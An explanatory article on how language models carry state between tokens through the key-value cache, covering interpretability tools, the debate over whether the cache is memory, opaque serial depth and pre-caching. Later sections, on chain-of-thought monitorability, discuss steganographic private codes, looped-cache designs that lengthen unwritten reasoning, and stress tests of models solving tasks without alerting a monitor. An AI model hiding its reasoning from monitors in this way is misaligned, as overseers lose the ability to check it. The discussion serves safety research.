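# Interpreting state that language models carry across generated tokens through attention and the key-value cache

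## What does a language model keep from one generated token to the next?

A large language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. For each new token, the software runs the whole network once, in a forward pass that produces a probability for every possible next token. A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers, and this text, called its reasoning trace or chain of thought, can take thousands of forward passes. After each pass, the software discards nearly everything the network computed. It keeps only the generated token and a store of numbers called the key-value cache, and all later passes build on both.

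Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a model's behaviour by its internal computations. Researchers were studying the state that models carry from one step to the next before today's models existed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in 1991, the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman analysed the way a small recurrent network's hidden states changed as it processed the successive words of a sentence. A recurrent network carries one fixed-size vector from word to word, while the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, carries a state that grows with every token.

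### One generation step

Each step takes a single token, $x_t$, at position $t$ in the sequence. A lookup table turns the token into a vector, which has 2,560 numbers in Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google with about four billion parameters. This vector is the start of the residual stream at that position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from the stream and adds a result back, so the vector entering any layer is the token's initial vector plus everything earlier layers have added.

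Each layer adds to the stream twice. If $r$ is the vector that enters the layer, and one leaves aside the steps that rescale it, then

$$r' = r + \text{Attn}(r), \qquad r_{\text{next}} = r' + \text{MLP}(r').$$

The multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a small network that processes each position separately. Attention is the only part of a layer that brings in information from other positions, so anything the earlier text contributes to the current pass must come through attention.

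Attention consists of several heads that run side by side. A head has learned matrices that turn the residual vector at a position into three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query at position $t$ stands for what the current position needs, the key at position $j$ for what that position has to offer, and the value for the content that the head copies if the two match. The head scores the match by a dot product, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values:

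$$\text{head}_t = W_O \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{tj}\, v_j, \qquad \alpha_{tj} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and the matrix $W_O$ maps the result back to the width of the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that a head uses queries and keys to determine which positions it copies from and, in a separate operation, uses the value and output matrices to determine what it copies.

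After the last layer, a matrix turns the outgoing residual vector, $o_t$, into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws a token at random according to those probabilities (sampling) or takes the most likely one (greedy decoding). The chosen token, $x_{t+1}$, is the input to the next step.

The sums in the head formula run only over $j \le t$, so no position can draw on later ones, and the keys and values at position $j$ never change once computed. As Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, a new generation step needs only one query, $q_t$, but it needs the keys and values of every position so far. Serving software therefore stores the keys and values instead of recomputing them. It first processes the whole prompt in one pass (prefill) and then decodes one token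 per pass, each time appending a new key and value for every head at every layer.

Oomerjee, Fountas and colleagues (2025), in *Bottlenecked Transformers*, write the step as a state update:

$$(h_t, o_t) = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

The state $h_t$ is the cache, which holds the keys and values of all positions up to $t$ at every layer. The function $f$ is the network. The final matrix and the softmax turn $o_t$ into probabilities for the next token. In an ordinary transformer, the update only appends to the cache, so researchers who have the full cache at the end of a trace also have the state at every earlier step. A recurrent network overwrites its state, so its final state does not contain the earlier ones.

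### The cached path and the sampled-token path

An earlier forward pass can influence a later one through the keys and values it stored (the cached path) or through the token it produced (the sampled-token path).

Suppose the prompt is the single token "Alice". Pass 1 produces "lost", pass 2 produces "her", and pass 3 is about to produce the next token, perhaps "hat". Pass 3 takes only "her" as input, and "Alice" and "lost" reach it only as stored keys and values. If a head at position 3 puts weights of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 on the three positions, its output is $W_O(0.80\,v_1 + 0.15\,v_2 + 0.05\,v_3)$, which comes mostly from $v_1$, the value that pass 1 computed at "Alice". This reuse of $v_1$ is the cached path from position 1 to position 3.

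The sampled-token path carries information through the text. Pass 1 gave probabilities, and sampling from them produced "lost". Pass 2 took "lost" as input and led to "her". If sampling had produced "found" instead, the later passes would have gone differently, even though the cache entry for "Alice" would have been exactly the same.

The two paths also combine. Pass 1 connects to pass 2 by a cached link and a token link, and pass 2 connects to pass 3 in the same two ways. Another cached link goes straight from pass 1 to pass 3, for five routes in total. With four passes there are 13 routes from the first to the last, and with ten there are 4,181, without counting different layers and heads separately.

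An experimenter can partly separate the sampled-token path from the cached one. Feeding the network a fixed text, regardless of what it would have sampled, cuts the sampled-token path and leaves the cached path intact. Zeroing every head's attention weight from position 3 to position 1 cuts the direct cached link. This does not remove "Alice" from pass 3 entirely, because heads in pass 2 may have copied information from position 1 into the residual stream at position 2, and the keys and values stored there in later layers would contain some of it.

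Each layer computes its keys and values from its input vector, so what the final layer adds at position $t$ is never cached. It can affect later passes only by changing which token the model generates.

### How large the cache is

For one sequence, the cache grows with each token by

$$2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{head dimension} \times \text{bytes per number},$$

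where the 2 stands for one key and one value. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, work this out for Gemma 3 4B at 16 bits, or two bytes, per number: 2 × 34 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 139,264 bytes, which is 136 KB. The residual vector at one layer takes 2,560 × 2 = 5,120 bytes, or 5 KB. The configuration on the *gm.nn.Gemma3_4B* page of Google's Gemma library has the same dimensions. It also gives eight query heads per layer against four key-value heads, since pairs of query heads share one set of keys and values, and this halves the cache.

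The same arithmetic for other small models in the comparison by Qasim and colleagues gives quite different results:

| Model | Layers | Key-value heads | Head dimension | Cache per token | One residual vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 | 2 | 64 | 12 KB | 1.8 KB |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 28 | 2 | 128 | 28 KB | 3 KB |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28 | 8 | 128 | 112 KB | 2 KB |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 4 | 256 | 136 KB | 5 KB |

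A model's parameter count is a poor guide to how much it stores per token. Qwen3-0.6B stores four times as much as the DeepSeek model, which has two and a half times as many parameters.

If every layer of Gemma 3 4B kept every entry, its cache would take 586 million bytes for a trace of 4,208 tokens, the average length in the experiments in *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025). But in 29 of the 34 layers, attention covers only a sliding window of the latest 1,024 positions, so the software can discard older entries. As *You Only Cache Once* (2024) explains, memory for such a layer stops growing once the text is longer than the window. The other five layers, the 6th, 12th, 18th, 24th and 30th, are global and keep every entry. With the older entries discarded from the sliding-window layers, the cache takes about 208 million bytes at 4,208 tokens, roughly a third of the full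 size.

The Gemma Team adopted this pattern of five local layers to each global one in Gemma 3 to limit cache memory over long contexts (*Gemma 3 Technical Report*, 2025). In a test model with two billion parameters and 32,000 tokens of context, the cache added 60% to memory use when every layer was global. Using short windows in most layers cut the increase to below 15%, with little loss in prediction quality. The larger Gemma 4 31B keeps the design, with 50 local layers out of 60 (*Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once*, 2026).

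The window matters for interpretability because it limits which cached positions the current pass can attend to directly. At the end of a 4,208-token trace, the current pass can attend directly to the first 3,184 positions in only five layers. In the other layers, it can still get their content indirectly, through positions inside the window that copied it earlier.

Each generation step also adds far more data to the cache than to the text. Gemma 3's vocabulary has 262,144 entries, so one sampled token carries at most 18 bits. The same step adds 136 KB to the cache, or about 1.1 million bits, though this storage size doesn't measure how much information the cache holds beyond what the text already determines.

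### Tools for reading a single pass

Researchers' standard methods for finding out what a vector inside a network represents start from the observation that its individual numbers, the neurons, tend to respond to several unrelated things. The usual unit of analysis is therefore the feature, a direction in the space of activations (the values a network computes on its way to the output) that stands for one recognisable property. On this view an activation $x$ is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions, $x \approx \sum_i a_i \phi_i$, and the projection of $x$ on $\phi_i$ measures how strongly feature $i$ is present. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires a feature both to predict the presence of the concept and to matter causally, so that pushing the activation along the direction changes the model's behaviour. They call the linear picture a useful approximation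 and cite representations that do not fit it. They also warn that even if one direction switches refusals on and off, the model may represent refusal in other ways too.

Sparse autoencoders find candidate features without labels. An encoder computes $c = \text{ReLU}(Mx + b)$, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and $c$ is far longer than $x$. A decoder then rebuilds $x$ as a sum of learned directions weighted by the entries of $c$. Training favours accurate reconstruction with only a few active entries in $c$. The learned directions form a dictionary, sometimes with millions of entries, and a researcher can try to name each entry from the texts that activate it. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) notes that Google has released a set of these autoencoders, Gemma Scope 2, for the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Barez and colleagues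 list known defects of these dictionaries, such as entries that never activate, duplicates, and features that change when training starts from a different random seed. They also report that many extracted features may have no causal role. An ordinary sparse autoencoder is also limited to input from one layer at one position.

The logit lens, introduced by the blogger nostalgebraist in *interpreting GPT* (2020), needs no training. It treats an intermediate residual vector as though it were the last one, applying the model's own normalisation and output matrix $W_U$: $\text{softmax}(W_U\, \text{norm}(r))$. In GPT-2, halfway through the word "autoregressive", the middle layers gave "autoreceptor" and later layers settled on the right ending. According to the post, the lens recovers only part of what an activation holds. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) summarises worse problems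 found in later work: the readings favour certain tokens, they are unreliable in early layers, and on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT, the method fails entirely. The tuned lens corrects for drift between layers with a learned map for each layer. A recent alternative, the Jacobian lens, uses the average effect that a small change in the activation has on the final layer, at the same position and at all later ones. It therefore covers effects across positions, but because it works on a fixed text, it leaves out effects that pass through the sampled tokens.

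Activation patching tests whether a model's internal values affect its output. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, replaces some internal values in one run with those from the other, and checks how the output changes. Qasim and colleagues ran a 135-million-parameter model on "What is the capital of Australia?" and "What language is spoken in France?". They then put the residual stream from the Australia run into the France run at each of the 30 layers in turn, and the model answered "Canberra" every time. The architecture guarantees that result because they replaced the entire stream. Patching is more informative when the replacement is small. *MicroLens* (2026), a viewer for the residual stream, displays it as a grid of layers by positions and lets the user replace one cell. A large change in the output is evidence that the cell held something the answer needed.

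Such a grid has a few hundred cells for a short prompt, but 143,072 for Gemma 3 4B and a trace of 4,208 tokens. The output under study also spans many tokens. Barez and colleagues observe that most current methods for finding circuits, the subnetworks behind a behaviour, explain how a model generates one specific token, and that behaviour unfolding over many tokens remains hard to analyse. Bogdan and colleagues similarly say that an account of one forward pass is too fine-grained for reasoning models, which take their own output as input.

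In an example from the original logit lens post, GPT-2 reads a text that ends by repeating an earlier phrase, so the next word has to be "plasma", which appeared in the previous sentence. At the last position, the logit lens showed no sign of "plasma" until the last few layers. The model had kept a representation of the word at an earlier position, so reading only the current position did not reveal it.

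## Is the cache a memory of its own or only a copy of the text?

The keys and values at a position result from a fixed calculation on the text up to that point, so the software could delete them and calculate them again. They can still seem like memory, as when GPT-2 keeps a representation of "plasma" at an earlier position. Some researchers conclude that a language model has no state except its text, and others that the cache is a working memory that lasts through a conversation. The two sides largely agree once one separates the information in the cache from the computation that produced it. There is still a limit on how long a chain of reasoning a model can carry out without writing any of it down.

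### Deleting the cache and rebuilding it

To test whether the cache holds anything beyond the text, Qasim and colleagues generated 30 tokens in two ways on each of six models with 135 million to four billion parameters. One run used the cache, and the other reprocessed the whole sequence at every step. Under greedy decoding, both runs produced the same tokens on all six models, but the run without the cache took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long.

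Qasim and colleagues also compared the stored numbers directly. A layer normalises the residual vector before it computes the keys and values, and it then rotates each key by an angle that depends on the position. They saved the residual vectors entering each layer, repeated these operations and compared the results with the cache. The results matched exactly in every layer with full attention, including in models compressed to 4 bits per weight. The test covered only thirty tokens, but the result doesn't depend on length, because the same operations in the same order on the same inputs give the same numbers.

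In Gemma 3 4B's 29 sliding-window layers, the rebuilt values matched the cache but the rebuilt keys did not, because the researchers had rotated the keys by their position in the whole text, while the software rotates them by their position in the window. The researchers then ran HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test about everyday situations, while recomputing keys and values layer by layer. The other five models scored exactly as they did with a cache, but Gemma's accuracy fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, about what guessing would give. The text was intact, but the simple recalculation had skipped the window's rules for positions and for what each head may attend to. A faithful rebuild therefore needs the text, the weights and the exact procedure that produced the original cache.

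### The whiteboard

If the text determines the cache, then perhaps the text is the only state worth talking about. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, defend this position. They write generation as

$$S_0 = \text{user input}, \qquad S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k),$$

where $M$ is the model, including the sampling step and its random seed, and $\oplus$ appends the new token to the sequence. Nothing but $S_k$ passes from one application of $M$ to the next. Levy and colleagues set the cache aside in a parenthesis, on the ground that it holds only what the model would otherwise recompute from the tokens.

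Their illustration is a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, the person's memory resets to what it was when they entered the room, and in each interval they can add one word to the board. They solve the problem by leaving notes for themselves. They may do several calculations mentally and write down only the result, or use a private shorthand, so an outside reader could easily misunderstand the board.

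Levy and colleagues use the analogy to challenge two assumptions people make when they treat a reasoning trace as an explanation. The first is that the text is complete. A program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each entry is a sum of products of earlier entries, needs the state 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 to produce 42, but the state doesn't include the multiplications. A different program could compute two numbers at a time and write down only the second. The other assumption is that the words mean the same to the model as to the reader. A program that adds 10 to every number it writes and subtracts 10 from every number it reads would have the state 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and would still arrive at 42. Likewise, the sentence "I need to reconsider this approach" might encode something else in a trace.

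The Catalan programs prove that incomplete traces and private codes are possible, but not that language models produce them. Levy and colleagues cite direct evidence of incompleteness from several studies in which traces left out factors that had influenced the answer. The evidence for private codes is more indirect. Researchers have trained models to write irrelevant reasoning and still give correct answers, so those traces can't simply be read as the reasoning behind the answers, but this doesn't show that they contain a code.

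The analogy also leaves out something important, which Levy and colleagues add in a note to a shorter web version of the paper. To match a real transformer, they say, the person would have to reread the board from the beginning before each interval and try to predict every word, reconstructing the mental work that led to it. The person would then no longer start the ten seconds with a blank mind, because the thinking behind each word on the board would be available again.

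### Information and computation

In a 2025 post, *How information flows through transformers*, janus based the opposite position on this point. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) condenses the argument into a paragraph used as a prompt in its experiments. An attention head copies from an earlier position what all the layers below it computed there, and the current pass does not repeat that computation. Information that has to move up $n$ layers and across $m$ positions can make these moves in any order, which gives $\binom{m+n}{n}$ routes, or 184,756 for ten layers and ten positions. This count doesn't measure how much information any route carries, or whether a trained model uses it.

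In *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, a post that accompanies the experiments, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues make the point more bluntly. They write that transformers are "stateful within a conversation" and that it is a misconception that nothing persists between tokens. They add that a company serving the model could recompute the cache each time without changing the next token. Levy and colleagues would agree with that, so the two sides do not dispute any fact about the architecture.

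Whether the cache adds information to the text and whether it saves computation are separate questions. All 1.1 million bits that Gemma 3 4B stores for a token can be computed from the text and the weights, so the cache entry gives no extra information to someone who has both, but it saves them from repeating the computation. Similarly, writing the prime factors 89 and 97 on a card next to the number 8,633 adds no information, because the number determines them, but it saves the next reader the work of finding them.

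The amount of computation the cache saves depends on the length of the text. With a cache, the network processes each position once, so a trace of 4,208 tokens requires processing 4,208 positions. Without one, the network processes one position at step 1, two at step 2, and so on, for a total of 8,855,736. That is more than 2,000 times as many, although graphics processors can handle the positions of one step in parallel, which removes much of the difference in running time.

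It is therefore misleading to say that a model forgets everything between tokens. Each new pass can use the results of the lower and middle layers at every earlier position, and only what the last layer adds is lost. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that each additional token enlarges the computation behind the next one by a fixed amount, whatever the token is, and researchers have tested this effect with meaningless filler tokens. But a person who reads the trace sees none of the intermediate results. The trace determines them, as 8,633 determines its factors, but the reader would have to run the network to find out what the model computed at each word.

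### When the text and the cache come apart

The cache is a function of the text only if the unmodified network computed it from the text now in the context. This stops being true if a system deletes old text but keeps its cache entries, because the entries then carry information about words that are no longer there. Systems that compress long reasoning traces, such as MEMENTO, therefore have to choose between keeping the old entries and rebuilding the cache. The cache also stops being a function of the text if someone alters the activations while the network fills it.

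Pearson-Vogel and colleagues altered the activations of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model with 64 layers. For each of nine concepts, such as cats, death and programming, they built a steering vector, a direction in activation space that separates prompts about the concept from neutral ones. They added the vector to the residual stream in layers 21 to 42 while the network processed a first user message and a fixed reply. Then they removed the vector, kept the keys and values, and appended a second message that asked whether the model detected an injected thought. They measured the probability of "yes" as the next word of the answer.

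The text was identical whether or not the researchers had injected a concept, and the model sampled none of it. Only the cache differed, so any change in the answer had to come through it. Injecting a concept raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3% when the prompt gave no background, but from 0.8% to 39.9% when the prompt included the summary of janus's argument and the abstract of an earlier paper on introspection.

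To test whether the cache also held the identity of the concept, the researchers gave the model a numbered list of all nine, shuffled between trials, and asked it to pick one. The logit lens at layer 62 recovered up to 1.66 bits, depending on the prompt, out of the 3.17 bits that a perfect readout of nine equally likely concepts would yield. Under the best prompt, it identified programming almost every time, death in 89% of cases and truth in 86%, but never cats or bread. The signal for "yes" appeared only around layer 48, above the steered layers. It came close to 100% near layer 60 under the most helpful prompt, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers, and most of it did not show in the sampled answers.

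The controls were mostly reassuring. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect, and the model's answers to questions with obvious answers shifted by less than 0.2 percentage points. But its answers to questions on which it was unreliable, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points, in some conditions more than its answers to the question about injected thoughts. The results also vary widely between prompts and models. On Llama 3.3 70B, the same background document lowered detection accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

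Whether this counts as introspection is disputed. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues claim only that the model can report an intervention. They cite work by Singh and colleagues, who found that models that pass such tests cannot reliably tell an edit of their activations from a matching change to the input. The dispute matters little for the question of memory, which requires only that later passes read the altered entries and that their output changed. However, the experiment does not show that an ordinary cache holds anything the text does not determine, because the researchers added the extra information themselves, and rebuilding the cache from the text would erase it.

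### How long unwritten reasoning can be

Even an unedited cache can hold reasoning that never appears in the text, but the architecture limits the length of that reasoning. A head in layer 10 reads keys and values computed at earlier positions from their input to layer 10. It then adds its result to the residual stream, so a head at a later position can read that result only in layer 11 or above. Each hop from one position to a later one therefore climbs at least one layer. In a model with $L$ layers, a path that avoids the sampled tokens has at most $L$ hops, however many tokens it spans. For Gemma 3 4B, the limit is 34 hops. Reasoning can continue past the limit only if the model outputs a result as a token and then processes that token from the first layer.

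The limit applies to the number of consecutive steps, not the amount of work, because many heads at thousands of positions can operate in parallel. Adding 1,000 numbers one after another takes 999 steps, but adding them in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on takes only ten rounds. Counting layers is also a crude measure, because people can disagree about what a layer is and some layers do more than others. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) replaces the layer count with a measure from the theory of computation.

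They treat a network as a circuit of simple gates. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. The depth of the circuit is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output, and the depth of a network with weights $\theta$ is that of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function:

$$\text{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{C}\ \max_{\text{paths } P \text{ in } C} \text{Length}(P).$$

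The minimum covers only circuits whose size is at most polynomial in the number of parameters. This excludes huge lookup tables, which could compute any function in very few steps. The opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between one point in the computation that a person can read, such as a token, and the next.

Finding the shallowest circuit is usually intractable, but any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output. The first hidden layer needs a multiplication and a ReLU, so it has depth 2. Each neuron in the second layer multiplies, adds four products in two rounds and applies a ReLU, for a depth of 4. The output needs a multiplication and two rounds of addition, for a depth of 3, which brings the total to 9.

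In a transformer whose tokens are all readable, an opaque path cannot extend beyond a single forward pass. Each layer sums over the $D$ numbers in an activation vector, which takes about $\log D$ rounds of addition, and attention also sums over the $T$ positions, which takes $\log T$ rounds. With $L$ layers, the opaque serial depth is $O(L(\log T + \log D))$. In a recurrent network, a path can also move to the next position within the same layer, so it can take $L$ steps up and $T$ steps sideways, for a depth of $O((L+T)\log D)$.

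With the dimensions of Gemma 3 4B and a text of 4,208 tokens, the transformer's expression is about 800 and the recurrent network's is about 48,000, again without the constants. Doubling the length of the text adds 34 to the transformer's figure and nearly doubles the recurrent network's. A model that feeds continuous vectors back into itself in place of words has a similar problem, because its depth grows with every such step.

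Brown-Cohen and colleagues also counted gates by hand for the Gemma 3 family. For the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, the upper bound is

$$11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T.$$

This is about 11,563 for a text of 4,208 tokens and 11,662 at the maximum of 131,072, so a text 31 times as long increases it by less than 1%. Length has little effect because only the global layers attend to the whole text. In the 4B model, which has five global layers, the coefficient of $\log_2 T$ is 10, or two per global layer. These figures are upper bounds on what a model could do in one pass, and they don't measure how much of that depth it uses.

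The bound also assumes that information can only move upwards through the cache. *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* (MBaert, 2026) describes a design in which it can move down. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times for each token, and different loops can share cache slots to save memory. With ten loops and five slots, loop 6 overwrites the slot of loop 1, so the next token's loop 1 reads what the previous token had computed by loop 6. Each token can then add about five loops to a chain of computation that never passes through the generated text, and the depth of that chain grows with the length of the text, as in a recurrent network.

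MBaert raised this because of speculation that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped model, and tested how long a chain of small calculations Astra could complete without writing out the steps. At a 50% success rate, its chains were about four times as long as those of the next best OpenAI model. Some of this lead came from shortcuts that predict the result without doing every step. On new versions of the test that defeat the most obvious shortcuts, Astra's chains were still about three times as long.

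Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said that the depth of Astra's computation graph is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* includes the reassuring argument that a looped transformer passes no more state between positions than an ordinary one, which keeps its depth bounded. This holds if each loop has its own cache slots, but not if loops share them as MBaert describes. OpenAI has not disclosed which arrangement, if either, Astra uses, and a benchmark score can't determine this.

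### What counts as readable

The calculation's result depends heavily on which points one marks as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer two ways to decide. One is to check whether people, or a language model in their place, can answer questions about the model's reasoning from a given point alone. The other is to ask what training optimised the point for. If training rewarded imitating human text, readers can expect to understand the point, though less so as other training pressures grow.

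DiffusionGemma, a Google model that refines a whole block of text over many steps, passes draft tokens and continuous vectors from one step to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) puts the model's opaque serial depth at up to 608,016 if these intermediate states are unreadable, which is 28.6 times that of the matching Gemma 4 model. If they are readable, the figure is 23,571, or 1.1 times. To support the lower figure, Engels and colleagues cut each vector down to a few likely tokens, and performance on their benchmarks did not fall. Most of the tokens that passed a probability threshold matched or resembled the final text at or near the same position.

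*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, September 2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes a more specific rule that one can apply before training begins. The rule counts a point as readable if it meets three conditions. First, pre-training on material that people understand, which may include code or images, must have taught the model to produce that kind of output there. Second, the output must consist only of symbols that got their meaning in this way, which rules out continuous vectors and invented vocabularies. Third, developers must not have changed the model so that it treats the symbols as another type of data. A point still counts as readable after ordinary reinforcement learning, even if that training leaves the trace garbled.

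The Redwood team also lets a gate compute any function of two 32-bit numbers and caps the circuit at $10^{26}$ gates. For a standard transformer with hidden dimension $d$ and a text of $S$ tokens, the resulting depth is roughly

$$L \cdot (4\lceil \log_2 d\rceil + \lceil \log_2 S\rceil + 17).$$

For Gemma 3 1B at its full length of 32,768 tokens, the formula gives 1,976, and a detailed count gives 1,954. The bound from Brown-Cohen and colleagues for the same model is 4,490. More permissive gates account for the difference, so the two methods' figures are not comparable.

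Sheffield and colleagues then estimated that the depth of open models has grown slowly over recent years, roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters active in a forward pass. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and developers increase active parameters with the square root of compute, depth will grow by about 22% a year and double every three to four years. No open model that reasons in text had a depth above 17,000. Developers have obtained longer reasoning mainly by letting models write more.

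Two recent models depart from the pattern. Kimi-K3 has more depth per layer because it uses a form of attention that software usually evaluates recurrently, which the Redwood researchers find somewhat concerning. They attribute DeepSeek-V4-Pro's high figure to a flaw in their measure. About 12,200 units of its depth come from a repeated normalisation that handles only 16 numbers at a time and has no learned parameters, so it could hardly contain hidden reasoning.

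### If the words stop meaning what they say

Both definitions end an opaque path wherever the model writes a token. If a model used its words as a private code, like the program that adds 10 to every Catalan number, the path would in effect continue through the text, and each further token would add the depth of another forward pass. For Gemma 3 27B and a trace of 4,208 tokens, the bound would rise from about 11,600 to more than 48 million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that the danger is real. Transformers can in principle hide messages in ordinary-looking text, which is called steganography, and the researchers expect that developers who fine-tuned a model to do this would eventually succeed. Reinforcement learning also pushes models in this direction, though less strongly, because it rewards traces that lead to correct answers whether or not people can follow them.

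Their main reply is that models learn what words mean by predicting text that people wrote, and the ordinary meanings are the useful ones for that task. They judge that reinforcement learning has so far shaped reasoning traces less than pre-training has, though much more of it could change this. They also cite stress tests by Emmons and colleagues and by Deng and colleagues, who gave models tasks that require a written trace and looked for prompts that would let the models solve them without alerting a monitor. The models struggled to avoid detection while solving the tasks. These tests are evidence against codes that a model could adopt on request, but weaker evidence against a code that might develop slowly over training.

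Sheffield and colleagues instead deliberately leave legibility out of their measure, because nobody can assess it until the model exists. Requiring a readable trace would also give developers a reason to train the trace until it looked like clean English, which could hide the problem without solving it. They suspect that keeping traces readable will be an easier technical problem if models cannot do much serial reasoning between tokens.

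A more direct test is to have a second system paraphrase the trace after every step or every few steps. A code that depends on exact wording would not survive, so if the model performs as well as before, it was probably not relying on one. The evidence on current models is mixed. Sheffield and colleagues cite an experiment in which rewording moderately reduced performance, partly because the paraphrases dropped words that expressed doubt. They also cite Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, in which a base model performed about equally well whether it was trained on original or paraphrased traces. Paraphrasing has to be frequent, because a model could otherwise finish a stretch of coded reasoning and state only its conclusion in plain words. It also adds a lot of computation, since each rewrite makes the existing cache useless and the software must compute a new one from the changed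 text.

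## Do models store at one token what later tokens will need?

To reason across several positions without writing the steps down, a model must do early steps at one position that later positions will use. It isn't obvious that models do this. The immediate purpose of each forward pass is to predict the next token, and later passes might benefit from its cached results only by accident. Researchers can predict, with some success, tokens several places ahead from the activations at a single position. They call this look-ahead, but it doesn't explain why the activations contain this information.

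*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations for why features computed at one token can be useful at later ones. In pre-caching, the model computes a feature for later positions to use, even though it does not help predict the next token. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the model computes features that help predict the next token, and the same features turn out to be useful later. For example, in "The keys to the cabinet are", representing the subject as plural is a breadcrumb because it helps the model predict "are" and will help again if a later sentence needs "they". A model would be pre-caching if it multiplied two numbers while reading the comma after them, several words before the text needed the product.

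### How training can reward work for later tokens

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a penalty for giving the true next token a low probability, added up over all positions. The loss at position $j$ depends on the pass at $j$, but also on the earlier passes whose keys and values it reads. To separate these influences, Wu and colleagues imagine that each position $i$ has its own copy of the weights, $\theta_i$. If $\ell_j$ is the loss at position $j$, the total training signal is

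$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i} \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j .$$

The terms with $j = i$ train each pass to predict its own next token. The terms with $j > i$ train the pass at $i$ to store whatever lowers the loss at later tokens, which makes pre-caching possible.

Myopic training removes the terms with $j > i$. The network still attends to earlier positions, but training treats their activations as constants when computing weight updates. A myopic model can therefore use breadcrumbs, but its training does not reward pre-caching. Wu and colleagues measure how much pre-caching matters with the myopia gap, the difference in loss between a myopic model and an ordinary one.

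They first built a task that practically requires pre-caching. Each position receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch that is on with probability $p$. If the switch is off, the model should output $x_n$. If it is on, the model should output

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}),$$

a sum over the ten preceding positions. A two-layer transformer can do this easily if every position computes $\sin(10x_n)$ in the first layer, so that the second layer only has to add up ten finished values. But $\sin(10x_n)$ is no use at position $n$ itself. Nor can a linear probe, a simple readout fitted to the activations, derive it from the raw number, since the two are almost uncorrelated.

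The probes found $\sin(10x_n)$ after the first layer of the ordinary models. With $p = 0.3$, the loss scaled by $p$ was 0.003 for the ordinary model and 1.03 for the myopic model, not much better than the 1.26 a model would get by always outputting zero. With $p = 0.01$, there is a 90% chance that none of the next ten positions will need a given sine. Even then, the ordinary model scored 0.096 and the myopic model 1.10.

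The gap between ordinary and myopic training was far smaller on real text. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters from scratch and got a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A control model that could not read earlier positions scored 5.33, so the myopic model obtained about 94% of the benefit of reading them. They also trained a model to predict only the next token while reading activations that the ordinary model had stored. It scored 3.26, so preparing for later tokens made the ordinary model only slightly worse at predicting the next one.

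These results favour the breadcrumbs hypothesis in small models. But in the Pythia family, the myopia gap grew with size from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and Wu and colleagues concluded that pre-caching is no longer negligible in the larger models. They fine-tuned the Pythia models rather than training them from scratch, and used training texts only 64 tokens long. We can therefore learn little from these experiments about how much a much larger model prepares over a trace of thousands of tokens.

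### Features that don't help with the next token

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, described another way such features can arise. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a circuit learned because it helps at position 40 will also run at position 10, where it may not help. They call this circuit sharing. For any feature at a given layer and position, they split the training signal into a direct part from the next token, a pre-cached part that passes through the feature to later losses, and a shared part that does not pass through the feature.

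One of their toy tasks shows why pre-caching matters for algorithms with more than one step. The input starts with ten random tokens, and each of the next ten must be the token that most often followed "A" in the random part. A model can solve this if every early position records whether the token before it was "A", although that record cannot help predict the next random token. Myopic models failed to learn the task.

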